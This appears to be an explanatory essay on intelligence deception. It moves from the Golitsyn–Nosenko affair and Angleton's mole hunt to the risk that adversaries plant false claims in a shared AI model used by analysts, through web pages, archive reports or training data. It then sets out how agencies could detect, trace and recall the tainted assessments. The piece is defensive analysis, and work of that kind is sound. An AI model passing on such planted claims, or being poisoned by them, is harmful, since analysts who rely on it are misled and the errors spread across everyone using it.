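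In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the United States. He told the CIA that the Soviets had penetrated Western intelligence and would send false defectors to discredit him. He even argued that the split between the Soviet Union and China was staged. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed much of this. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's story, Angleton and others at the CIA concluded that Nosenko was one of the false defectors.

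The CIA held Nosenko in solitary confinement for more than three years. A later internal review accepted him as genuine and the agency hired him as a consultant, though a few former officers never agreed. Angleton's search for a Soviet agent inside the CIA found none, but it ruined the careers of several loyal officers. Congress later allowed the agency to compensate some of them. The search also hurt intelligence work against the Soviet Union, because officers had little reason to recruit Soviet sources whom Angleton's staff would probably dismiss as plants. William Colby forced Angleton out in December 1974.

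Golitsyn's warning about false defectors made his theory almost impossible to disprove. A defector who agreed with him seemed to confirm it, and so did one who disagreed. A real sign of deception has to be more common among false sources than honest ones, and an honest defector could easily have disagreed with Golitsyn. If a service told its shared model to distrust any source that contradicted a trusted one, it would spread Angleton's mistake to every analyst who used the model.

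### After a service finds a planted claim

When analysts work with separate tools, one analyst can discover a lie while the others still believe it. People in several places doubted Curveball for years, but their doubts did not reach everyone who relied on him. A shared model makes correction easier, because one audit can fix the answers that everybody receives. The auditors might block a web page, withdraw a report from the archive or have the developer retrain the model.

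A model with many users gives a service more chances to notice a problem. If 100 teams each have an independent 1% chance of spotting a planted claim, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The chance would be lower if the teams all trust the model in the same way. A team that notices the claim also needs somewhere to report it, and Directive 505 requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on a model's performance.

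Correcting the model does not correct assessments that analysts have already written with it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) sets out how American agencies withdraw bad intelligence. An agency that has serious doubts about a report's accuracy or its source sends a "substantive recall" to everyone who received the report. Other agencies must be able to identify quickly which of their own products repeat or rely on the recalled report, and must warn their readers. The procedure also provides for a shared database where users can check whether a report has been recalled.

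That procedure starts with a document, but a claim planted in a model may not be traceable to one. If the claim came from a web page or a false report in the archive, investigators can search the model's logs for the page's address or the report's number and find the answers that used it. But if the model learned the claim in training, there is no document to look for. Investigators would have to rerun analysts' old questions on a saved copy of the faulty model and see which answers contained the claim. An agency that deletes the old model as soon as it finds the fault, or never logged the questions, cannot do this.

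Even if the logs are complete, searching them for the planted claim could miss omissions, such as a model's failure to list "missile store" among the compound's possible uses. Graves, who writes mainly about models that misbehave on their own, recommends that agencies track which products each AI system has influenced so that they know which judgments to reopen. If thousands of analysts use the model every day, agencies might have to review much of what they have written since the fault appeared.

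The service may also want to keep its discovery quiet. A deceiver who sees the planted pages disappear from search results will know that somebody has found them and can try another story. If the service warns its analysts privately and leaves the pages online, it can watch what the deceiver adds. The pages are also evidence of what someone wants to hide. For example, if three new pages describe a compound in a small provincial town as a disused fuel depot, the service has good reason to photograph the compound by satellite.
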